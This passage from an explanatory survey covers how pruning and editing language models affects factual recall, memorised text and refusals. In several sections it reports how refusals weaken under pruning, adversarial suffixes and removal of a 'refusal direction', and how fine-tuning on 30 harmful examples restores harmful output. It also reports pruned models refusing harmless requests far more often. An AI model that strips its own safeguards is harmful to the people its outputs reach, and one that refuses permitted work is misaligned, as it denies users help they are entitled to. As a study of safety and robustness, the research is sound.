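| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 7.6 | 72.1 | 58.3 |
| | 20% | 7.3 | 71.1 | 52.3 |
| | 50% | 9.8 | 66.5 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0% | 12.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| | 20% | 11.6 | 70.0 | 51.7 |
| | 40% | 12.1 | 67.7 | 39.4 |
| | 60% | 13.5 | 63.4 | 31.7 |

At 20% sparsity, both models lose only about one point on average across the nine tests, but six to seven points on MathQA, the only mathematics test. With 40% of its expert neurons removed, the mixture-of-experts model predicts web text as well as before but loses a third of its MathQA score. Pruning would probably harm free-written solutions more than it harms answers to MathQA, which is multiple choice, but none of these tests required written solutions. The mixture-of-experts model ran 1.11 times as fast at 20% sparsity and 1.51 times as fast at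 60%.

Removing half of a model's experts can be almost harmless for writing code, according to earlier work cited in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), but removing three quarters may disrupt the reasoning a model writes out. The paper prunes Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model, from 256 experts per layer to 64. The pruned model often failed to finish programming problems because its reasoning repeated word for word until it reached the token limit. The remaining experts were also stored at only about 2 bits per weight, so pruning may not be the sole cause. The attempted repairs leave those experts unchanged and add a rank-8 correction to each, and one version also restores two of the deleted experts.

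## What does pruning do to facts, memorised text and refusals?

Most pruning methods select what to delete by its effect on general text or average scores, without specifying what should happen to particular facts, memorised passages or refusals of harmful requests. Experiments have found losses in all three, sometimes when perplexity changes very little.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

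*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested a pruned model's recall of facts separately from its use of information in the prompt. The study used SparseGPT to zero individual weights, without retraining, in four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. Some questions came with no supporting text, so the model had to recall the answer. Others came with a passage that contained either the true answer or a made-up one in its place. In a last group of tasks, the prompt showed 32 points, each made of four random integers and a label, and the model had to label a new point. A randomly generated function produced the labels, so no knowledge from training could help.

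The table shows the highest sparsity at which the four models' average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value:

| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Prompt or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a passage | Prompt or weights | 60% |
| DisentQA, passage with a made-up answer | Prompt | 70% |
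| Labelling points from examples | Prompt | 60–70% |

Models that were small from the start showed the same pattern. Accuracy on questions without a passage fell by more than 5% from the 30B OPT model to the 13B one, but with a passage, even the 6.7B model stayed within 5% of the 30B model. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas one small mechanism can handle many kinds of prompt. They advise giving a smaller model the relevant documents instead of relying on its memory.

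This loss may not show up in perplexity. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* summarises results from the LLM-KICK benchmark. At 25–30% sparsity, pruned models got clearly worse at knowledge-heavy tasks, with almost no rise in perplexity. Under fixed patterns such as 2:4, they lost over 97% of their accuracy on one set of factual questions.

In a more recent test of structured pruning, *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) removed MLP neurons from Llama-3.2 base models, starting with those whose gate and up weights had the narrowest range. Removing 10% of the neurons from the 3B model lowered its MMLU score from 56.1% to 43.3%, a loss of 41% of its lead over guessing. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format, rose from 9.4% to 13.1%. With 60% of the neurons removed, the MMLU score was close to guessing, but the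 IFEval score was still 13.3%.

That contrast is weaker than it looks. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so both IFEval scores are very low, and the program that scores the answers checks their format, not their quality. The GSM8K maths score also fell by almost half, so the loss wasn't limited to facts. The pattern also depended on how Martra chose the neurons, since three other rules severely damaged the 1B model after a 10% cut.

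Pruning doesn't always damage a model's recall of facts before its ability to answer from a supplied passage. In *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), removing about 1% of the MLP neurons lowered scores on SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, by 17.8 to 64.5 points in three model families. Some of this drop may reflect trouble with the form of the answer. After a 3% cut, a 1.5B Qwen model gave a usable answer to only 78 of 100 yes/no questions, and all 78 were "yes". Language also matters, since the large drop in Swahili that *The Benchmark Illusion* measured occurred even though every prompt included the source passage. The thresholds from 2023 are therefore for fairly large models working in English, and smaller models or other languages may behave differently.

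A pruned model may still rank the right answer highly when it gives a wrong one. On questions where the pruned Qwen3-8B in *The Benchmark Illusion* could pick the right answer from a list but not generate it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. Pruning cut the model's accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when it always chose the most probable next token, but the share of questions with a correct answer among ten random samples only fell from 57.0% to 56.3%. Smaller Qwen3 models more often lost the ability to pick the answer too. The prompts included a passage with each question, so these results don't show whether facts stored in the weights survive in the same way.

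### Memorised passages

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which may expose private or copyrighted material. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, greatly reduced this by removing attention heads chosen without looking at any memorised text. They count a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first $k$ tokens, continues with exactly the next $k$ when it always picks the most probable token.

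To find unneeded heads, they gave every head $h$ an on/off switch with a trainable number $\alpha_h$, froze the model's weights and minimised

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{switched}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}\big)+\lambda\sum_h\sigma(\alpha_h)$$

on Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. A head is on while $\sigma(\alpha_h)$, the logistic function of its number, is above 0.5. The first term penalises any rise in the loss on this text, and the second pushes heads to switch off. Out of 1,000 training steps, they kept the setting with the best perplexity relative to the full model.

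In GPT-2 XL this removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. The last three columns of the table count the passages that the model still recited, for three values of $k$:

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 10.1 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| | 729, chosen | 9.2 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| | 729, random | 146.8 | 140 | 330 | 910 |
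| Pythia-6.9B | None | 6.9 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| | 374, chosen | 6.7 | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 |
| | 374, random | 17.2 | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 |

Removing random heads from GPT-2 XL reduced recitation even more, but only because it ruined the model. In Pythia, removing the chosen heads reduced recitation slightly more than removing random ones did, and perplexity on WikiText-103 improved. This is better evidence that pruning can reduce recitation without harming general text prediction. However, the improvement is weak evidence about the model's general quality, because the text used to select the heads also came from WikiText-103.

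The counts probably overstate how much memorised text the models lost. The test used only passages that the unpruned model could reproduce exactly, so any change to the model could only lower the count, and a single wrong token removes a passage from it. If a pruned model got each token right 95% of the time, independently, it would reproduce 16 tokens exactly in 44% of cases and 50 tokens in only 8%, even though most of its tokens would still be correct.

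Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also measured the models' confidence. In GPT-2 XL, the gap between the two highest token scores averaged 7.68 on memorised text and 2.02 on other text. Pruning lowered these gaps to 3.86 and 1.76. A gap of 7.68 makes the top token about 2,200 times as probable as the second, and a gap of 3.86 about 47 times. Attention was also more focused on single tokens in memorised text, and pruning reduced this difference. They stress that these are correlations, so the loss of focus may not be why the models stop reciting memorised text.

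They warn that a lower count does not guarantee privacy. Their test always took the most probable token, so someone who samples at random, uses longer prompts or attacks the model deliberately might still extract the text. The sampling results for Qwen3-8B illustrate this risk, because a token that has dropped from most probable to third most probable is still easy to sample in a few tries.

### Refusals

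Removing layers makes small models refuse far less often. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed an eighth to a quarter of the layers from four instruction-trained models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66–97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by their wording and did not check whether the other responses were harmful. Many may have been useless, since the same cuts reduced the models' maths scores almost to zero.

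Retraining a pruned model can restore refusals, but it can also change which requests the model refuses. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of 100 harmless ones. Retraining on a mix that included examples of refusals brought back this excessive caution, while a mix without them produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A single safety score that averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered would not show this change, because it would be 73% for the original model and 72% for the one retrained without refusal examples.

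Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a cause inside the model. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To find it, researchers subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

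Removing the refusal direction from a model's residual stream makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Both interventions still worked after Chhabra and Khalili zeroed half the weights of two Llama models, so refusal still depended on a single direction. However, pruning changed that direction. Quantization, which stores every weight at lower precision, left it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original.

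The table compares this shift with the share of 100 harmful requests that the models failed to refuse. An adversarial suffix is a string of text added to the end of a request to keep the model from refusing it.

| Model | Pruning method | Cosine with original direction | Plain request | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| | Wanda, general calibration text | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
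| | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| | Smallest weights | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| | Wanda, general calibration text | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |
| | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |

Pruning with Wanda hardly changed how either model responded to plain requests, but it made both easier to attack. Chhabra and Khalili attribute this to a shift in the refusal direction, though their results make that explanation doubtful. In both models, calibrating Wanda on refusals shifted the direction more than calibrating it on general text, yet fewer attacks succeeded. The cosine similarities between the original and pruned directions are also hard to interpret, because most of the pruned models' directions came from a different layer or token position than the original's.

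This shift in internal features seems to be typical of pruning. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compressed the image-processing parts of two models and compared matching internal features before and after. The average cosine similarity was 0.10 and 0.47 after pruning with Wanda, and 0.69 and 0.73 after 4-bit quantization. They also report a sharp drop in genuine refusals after pruning.

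Chhabra and Khalili's repair adds $\alpha\,r\,r^\top W$ to the matrices that write to the residual stream in one layer, which amplifies what they already write along the original refusal direction $r$. For Llama-2 pruned with general calibration text, this lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. The unpruned model's rate was 9%. Benchmark scores barely changed, but the repaired layer becomes less sparse.

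Another approach protects refusals during pruning. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, build on a method that decides anew for each batch of prompts which parts of the model to skip. Their version works as follows:

1. In advance, record how active each channel (an input to an attention output matrix or MLP down projection) is on general text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts.
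2. For each new batch, run a few important tokens through the next layers as a cheap probe.
3. Compare the probe's activity with the two sets of prompts. If it looks more like the harmful set, reserve some of the places for the channels that are most active on harmful prompts.
4. Fill the other places with the channels that have the highest ordinary pruning scores, and skip the rest.

With 30% of the channels skipped, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of prompts from a collection of jailbreak attempts under the new method, compared with 38% under the original method and 32% under random pruning. Patel and colleagues don't give the unpruned model's refusal rate, so it is unclear how much of the lost refusal behaviour the new method recovers. The pruned model's decisions matched the unpruned model's 74% of the time with the new method and 62% with the old one, so the new method still changed about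 a quarter of them. It saves computation but doesn't make the model smaller, because the choice of channels depends on the input and all the weights have to stay available.

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers can make safety-trained models refuse more often, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

### Where are the facts?

Editing and pruning research seem to disagree about which layers store facts. Causal tracing, the method behind ROME, points to MLPs in the middle layers, though critics have shown that it is a poor guide to where to edit a particular fact. Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers, mostly deep ones, before its MMLU score collapsed, and concluded that shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge.

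These findings conflict less than the words "middle" and "shallow" suggest. In GPT-2 XL, the traced effect peaked at layer 15 of 48, and in GPT-J the traced range was layers 3 to 8 of 28. Deleting the deeper half of either model would leave those layers in place. Jin and colleagues' results also fit the emphasis on MLPs in the tracing work. Removing 60% of the MLP weights from LLaMA-13B hurt recall more than removing 60% of the attention weights, by 14%, while the two cuts did about equal damage to the model's ability to label points from examples. The MLPs hold about twice as many weights, so the MLP cut removed more of the model, but that alone wouldn't explain why only recall suffered more.

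Agreement between the two methods still wouldn't prove that a fact has one location, because tracing tests whether restoring a layer's output is enough to bring an answer back, while pruning tests whether the model can answer without that layer. Suppose three layers each add one unit of evidence for an answer, and the model needs at least two units to give it. Removing any one layer leaves two units, so the answer survives and no layer seems to store the fact. If noise wipes out two of the three contributions, restoring either one brings the answer back, so tracing attributes the fact to that layer. An experimenter could make any of the three layers look like the fact's location by choosing which two contributions to wipe out.

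Losing a fact when a layer is removed doesn't prove that the layer stored it. The layer may instead have passed the information on or turned it into words. Removing attention heads stopped GPT-2 XL from reciting most of its memorised passages, but those heads may only have supplied input to the MLPs. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, because removing a different set of 558 heads, chosen on another benchmark, also cut recitation to between 1,133 and 2,200 passages. This is evidence that recitation doesn't depend on a few particular heads, but it doesn't show that the text is stored in attention.

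The evidence from layer removal also depends on how researchers score the answers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the pruned models on MMLU. Removing the earliest layers did most of the damage when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the options. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores sharply. Deep layers may therefore seem unimportant for recall partly because of the test format. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether knowledge is stored in shallow or middle layers or has no particular location.

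## Can either method remove a chosen behaviour?

Ordinary pruning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but researchers have also weakened chosen behaviours deliberately by pruning the parts of the model that matter most for them. This works fairly well for some broad behaviours, such as answering harmful requests. Editing can stop a model from giving one particular answer. Neither method reliably erases the underlying information, and researchers have recovered some of it through further training or repeated questions.

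### Selective Pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced an early method of this kind, called Selective Pruning. It is a form of machine unlearning, which tries to remove something a model has learned without training the model again from scratch. The method needs two samples of text: a forget set that shows the unwanted skill, and a retain set that shows what the model should still be able to do. The score of a neuron $n$ is

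$$\mathrm{Score}(n)=\frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n)+\epsilon},$$

where $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on each set, and a tiny $\epsilon$ avoids division by zero. The method deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, measures the remaining neurons again, and repeats. This gave slightly better results than one large cut, perhaps because other parts of a model can take over the work of a deleted part.

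Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability. Their forget set was code from GitHub, and their retain set was a large mixed collection of text with most of the code filtered out. In OPT-6.7B, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on other text by 5%, and an 80% reduction on code came with a 20% reduction on other text. Separating one programming language from the others was harder. Removing Python harmed performance on other code more than removing all code harmed performance on ordinary text.

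Deleting MLP neurons was usually more selective than deleting parts of attention heads. In OPT-1.3B, the gap between the accuracy lost on code and on other text reached 59.6 points with MLP neurons and 28.4 with attention. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. OPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected the opposite. The models also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

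Pochinkov and Schoots also used the method to reduce toxic text. After they deleted 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, the share of its comments that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, the share fell from 1.5% to zero, and the MMLU score dropped by only 0.6 points. With 1,000 comments per test, 1.5% is only 15 comments, so the Llama result is weak evidence that toxic output had stopped. They did not retrain any of the pruned models to see whether the lost behaviour would return.

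### When two skills share neurons

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) applied Selective Pruning to four models with 2 to 70 billion weights. It could remove grade-school maths while keeping Python programming. When they tried to remove programming and keep maths, the models wrote nonsense, even with only 0.01% of the neurons deleted, which would be about 46 neurons in Llama-3-8B.

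They attribute this to the two skills sharing neurons. In Gemma-2B, for example, they found neurons that respond strongly to programming keywords but also respond to numbers. The scoring formula may be part of the problem, because it uses a ratio, which doesn't measure how important a neuron is overall. A neuron with an average activation of 0.3 on code and 0.1 on maths scores 3, the same as a neuron with activations of 30 and 10. But if their output weights are similar, deleting the second takes 100 times as much away from the model's maths.

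Li and colleagues propose two alternatives that leave the weights unchanged. The better one, Key Space Detection, records the neuron values in an MLP for questions that use the unwanted skill, then draws a box around them. When a later question falls inside the box, the system stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending 15 standard deviations either side of the average caught nearly all maths questions, and programming questions began to fall inside only when the box was widened to about 20. On most tasks the method cut the target skill by more than 80% and other skills by less than 10%.

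Like the editor GRACE, this is really a filter. It can work very well when users reach the model only through a company's service, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) remove individual weights instead of neurons to learn how models produce harmful answers. They don't present the method as ready for use in products. Their paper was first titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* and later revised as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*.

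They score each weight by its effect on the probability of a harmful answer. If $\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})$, the score of weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right],$$

averaged over many harmful prompts and answers. This is the same product of weight and gradient that LLM-Pruner uses, but without the absolute value. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I$. If $I$ is −3, removing the weight raises the loss by 3 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If $I$ is 3, the weight was holding the answer back, and removing it makes the answer more likely. A method that used absolute values would delete both weights, and their effects would cancel.

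The full procedure is:

1. Collect harmful answers from a copy of the model whose safety training the researchers have bypassed, and list the weights that do most to support those answers.
2. Compute the score with absolute values on ordinary instructions and answers, and list the weights that matter most for them.
3. Set to zero every weight that is on the harmful list but not on the ordinary one.

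The second list protects weights that are very important to everything the model does, which a ratio can fail to do. The remaining weights make up about 0.0005% of the model, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. A single ROME edit changes far more weights, though most of them only slightly.

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on new harmful requests in five categories, including malware and hate speech, using attacks that usually get past refusals. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail, so vague or garbled answers scored low. Scores fell sharply for all three main models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

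Zeroing a small number of randomly chosen weights of the same sizes had almost no effect. Removing the next-ranked weights on the harmful list reduced harm less than removing the top ones. These controls show that the effect depends on which weights are removed.

Pruning weights chosen only from examples about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed examples that overlapped with the test category. The lists of weights for different harms overlapped more with one another than with a list for trivia questions. Different kinds of harmful answer therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights.

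Against five further kinds of attack, pruning reduced the harm score by between 32% and more than 99%. The reduction was smallest after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, when the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.153 with pruning and 0.224 without. In Llama, long prompts with many harmful examples also restored part of the behaviour.

### Why safety training makes pruning easier

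The separation is clearest in models with safety training. The table shows the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points. All columns use the same attack, and for the last column the researchers also disabled the model's refusals.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After, with refusals disabled |
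|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 92.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5 | 96.3 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| Mistral-7B, no explicit safety training | 18.3 | 65.5 | 12.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 70.4 | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | – | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | – | 99.1 | 72.8 |

The last column is the most informative because pruning can lower the harm score either by making the model worse at writing harmful answers or by making it refuse more often. In Mistral-7B, the reduction nearly disappeared once refusals were removed, so most of it had come from extra refusals. In Llama and Qwen, pruning had weakened the model's ability to write harmful answers.

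OLMo is useful here because its developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, mainly added refusals. The deeper separation appeared after preference training, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. Orgad and colleagues caution that only a controlled experiment could show whether preference training caused the separation.

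The Qwen results don't fit the pattern as well. Harmful answers were almost as easy to separate before instruction training as after it. Orgad and colleagues note that the base Qwen models already refuse 40–48% of requests under the same attack, and suggest that the models' pretraining data contained examples of refusals. Model size also matters, since pruning the smallest Qwen model tested, with 1.5 billion weights, could not reduce harmful answers without also damaging other abilities.

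In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Orgad and colleagues used examples of such advice to choose weights and removed them before the fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but it spread to other topics much less often. Removing the weights behind harmful answers instead helped only occasionally, so preventing two behaviours that both look like "harmfulness" can require removing different weights.

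### The cost in unnecessary refusals

Standard benchmarks miss a large side effect of this pruning. TriviaQA accuracy fell by only four points in both Llama and the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. But Orgad and colleagues found that pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen model still gave a full answer 93% of the time, but it apologised first in 73% of cases.

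The pruned models also refused more often when asked only to explain why a request was harmful. Llama's refusal rate rose from 50% to 100%, and Qwen's from 1% to 99%. When the researchers bypassed these refusals, the explanations were still fairly good. A judge model rated Llama's 4.2 out of 5 and Qwen's 3.9, down from 4.6 and 5.0 before pruning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that writing harmful answers and understanding harm depend largely on different weights.

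That conclusion seems right for explanations, but pruning also made the model worse at recognising harmless requests. When asked whether such requests were harmful, the unpruned Llama wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time and the pruned one 32%. A company using the pruned model for content moderation would have to deal with both its refusals and its false alarms.

### Facts can't be cut out the same way

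Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual recall to test whether any ability can be separated like this. They took 1,000 TriviaQA questions, scored the weights on the model's own answers and pruned by varying amounts. In all three models, the harm score fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. When they had targeted harmful answers instead, the harm score dropped steeply before factual accuracy changed much.

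They interpret this as evidence that factual knowledge shares its weights with many other abilities. However, the control is imperfect, because a useful harmful answer needs facts and the scorer gives credit for specific information. A model that has lost its facts should therefore score lower even if nothing else is wrong with it. The experiment also targeted factual recall as a whole rather than one particular fact.

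Still, single facts are likely to be hard to remove by pruning, as the two stored keys from the ROME example show. The fact being edited has the key $(1,0)$, so it uses only the first neuron. The other fact has the key $(1,1)$ and uses both. Because the facts share the first neuron, deleting it removes the first fact's output and part of the second's. ROME's edit changed the first fact and left the second alone. Editing can change one fact without changing another even when they share all their neurons, as long as their keys differ.

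### The behaviour can come back

Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, which restored much of their ability to write harmful answers. Thirty examples could not have taught the models the content of so many different answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

The recovery was incomplete. The revised paper describes harmful generation as "largely" restored in its main text but "partially" restored in its appendix. Some answers had the form of a harmful reply, with a topic and numbered steps, but no usable content. A judge model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Without pruning, fine-tuned models had a median score of 9. Pruning lowered the scores, with many more answers rated between 1 and 4. Pruning therefore makes misuse somewhat harder, even for people who can retrain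 the model, but does not prevent it.

### Unsafe tickets

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, April 2026) presents a more practical version, which aims to make models safer without any training, on modest hardware. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks, or "tickets", that can do its work on their own. Si and colleagues propose that some of these subnetworks produce unsafe answers.

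They first collect safe and unsafe answers from the model itself, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer from one model may not get one from another. They then calculate Wanda's score for each weight, counting only the tokens of the answer, and divide its value on unsafe answers by its value on safe ones:

$$I_{ij}=\frac{|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X^{\text{unsafe}}_j\|}{|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X^{\text{safe}}_j\|+\epsilon}.$$

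The weight $W_{ij}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and nearly cancels. This leaves a comparison of how active input $j$ is in unsafe and safe answers, which is very close to the score in Selective Pruning. The search removes 10% of the weights in one matrix at a time and stops when it has removed 3% of the total. It pruned only attention output matrices and down projections, whose inputs are the same units that Selective Pruning scores.

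The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with alternatives, were:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Preference training | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking (fine-tuning that scrambles unsafe answers) | 0.0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Long safety prompt | 0.0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning, all matrices at once | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
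| Pruning, one matrix at a time | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Pruning one matrix at a time nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but it doubled unnecessary refusals and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by almost a point. Si and colleagues call the loss of general performance negligible, which these numbers don't support. Unnecessary refusals rose less in the larger Mistral models. In the one with about 23 billion weights, they rose from 16.3% to 24.3%, while unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.8%.

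On harmful prompts, the smaller model's refusal rate rose 37.5 points, from 55.7% to 93.2%, but its rate of unsafe answers fell by only 21.6 points. If no answer counts as both a refusal and unsafe, the other 16 or so points of new refusals must have replaced answers that were already safe, so they prevented no harm.

Si and colleagues also found that the pruned model predicted the text of unsafe requests as well as before, but gave a lower probability to the first words of an unsafe answer and a higher one to phrases of refusal. This suggests that pruning mostly changed how the model begins its reply. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues found that the safety benefit of pruning a newer version of the same Mistral model largely disappeared when refusals were disabled. Orgad and colleagues pruned thousands of times less of the model, so the two methods are not equivalent, but in both cases Mistral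 seems to become safer mainly by refusing more.

### Deleting a fact by editing

An editor can try to delete a fact by making the model stop giving the answer. The usual tests of editing would count this as a success if the old answer is no longer the model's top answer. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argue that this standard is too low for sensitive information. If someone can extract ten possible phone numbers from a model and one of them is right, the number is not private. An attacker might be able to try several passwords, or message several possible addresses at once.

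They therefore give the attacker a budget of $B$ guesses. The attack succeeds on a fact if the correct answer $y_i$ is in the set $C_i$ of candidates extracted from the model:

$$\mathrm{AttackSuccess}@B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i\in C_i],\qquad |C_i|=B.$$

With $B=20$, two kinds of attack recovered many of the facts that ROME had supposedly deleted from GPT-J:

- The first kind needs the model's weights. It multiplies the residual stream after intermediate layers by the output matrix, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. The deleted answer was among the candidates 38% of the time.
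- The other kind only needs to ask questions. A second model rewords the original prompt many times, and the attacker samples answers to the rewordings. This succeeded 29% of the time.

The first result fits the earlier evidence that many layers contribute to a fact. ROME optimises only the model's final output, so traces of the old answer can remain in the layers before it.

The second result shows how much harder deletion is than ordinary editing. Suppose each reworded question has the same independent chance of producing the old answer. If that chance is only 1.7%, there is a 29% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will produce the old answer. An edit that works on more than 98% of rewordings would therefore score very well on the usual generalization test but still reveal nearly a third of the deleted facts over 20 attempts each.

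Patil and colleagues also tested defences. One trained the edit to remove the answer from the intermediate layers as well as the output. The defence cut the success of the first attack from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's other knowledge, but helped less against attacks it had not been designed for. Adding reworded prompts to the edit, the obvious defence against rewording, failed unless the edit was so strong that it damaged other knowledge. These experiments are from 2023, and newer editors that generalize better may also delete better. They would need to pass the same kind of test, because a high efficacy score is weak evidence that a fact can no longer be recovered.

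### Which targets suit each method

Editing is the better choice when the target is one answer to one question. A tendency to insult people or to write malware has no single subject for ROME or MEMIT to edit, so they would have to edit each topic separately. Such a tendency may also be spread across many layers, which could make it harder to edit. In Orgad and colleagues' models, five to seven consecutive layers were enough to control refusal, but no single quarter of the layers accounted for harmful answers. That doesn't prove an edit to one layer would fail, because edits can override what other layers contribute.

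Some changes to behaviour are simple enough to make with an edit, as Chhabra and Khalili's single-layer repair of refusals showed. Broader changes to the weights can also reduce toxic text. In a result that Pochinkov and Schoots quote for comparison, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model. This reduced toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. The method is not model editing in the usual sense, but it weakened a general tendency without deletion.

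Pruning suits broad behaviours that have many examples and use weights partly separate from those behind other abilities. Harmful answers in a large, safety-trained model meet both conditions. Programming and maths may be too closely connected to separate, at least with methods that delete whole neurons, and factual recall seems to be connected to almost everything. Developers can't tell whether a behaviour is separate enough without trying to prune it. They should also test the pruned model on harmless requests close to the target, where pruning did most of its damage.

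Neither method is well suited to removing a secret, such as a private address. Pruning is too imprecise to remove a single fact, and after an edit, an attacker can sometimes still find the answer within 20 guesses.

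## What happens when a model is both edited and pruned?

Pruning an edited model usually weakens its edits, so it is generally better to prune first and edit afterwards. The main evidence comes from Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning. They pruned only by zeroing individual weights, so the evidence on dropping whole layers is less direct.

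### Measuring a combination

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B. MEMIT, LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning changed 50 zsRE answers per batch, and each result is an average over ten batches. Wanda and SparseGPT, which use calibration text to choose which weights to set to zero, pruned the model to between 25% and 75% sparsity. GPTQ and AWQ quantized the model to lower precision.

The researchers applied each pair of methods in both orders and computed two measures. Order-free error is how far the better order's score falls short of perfect. Order sensitivity is the difference between the two orders' scores. If edits succeed 70% of the time when editing comes first and 95% when pruning comes first, the order-free error is 0.05 and the order sensitivity is 0.25.

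Editing a pruned model fills in the entries that pruning set to zero, so the model is no longer sparse. Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore compressed the model again after editing.

### Edits fade as sparsity rises

The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded with Wanda. The last row gives the pruned model's accuracy on the MMLU exam without edits.

| Order | No pruning | 25% sparsity | 45% | 55% | 65% |
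|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then pruning | 99 | 96 | 65 | 31 | 8 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 99 | 99 | 94 | 80 | 50 |
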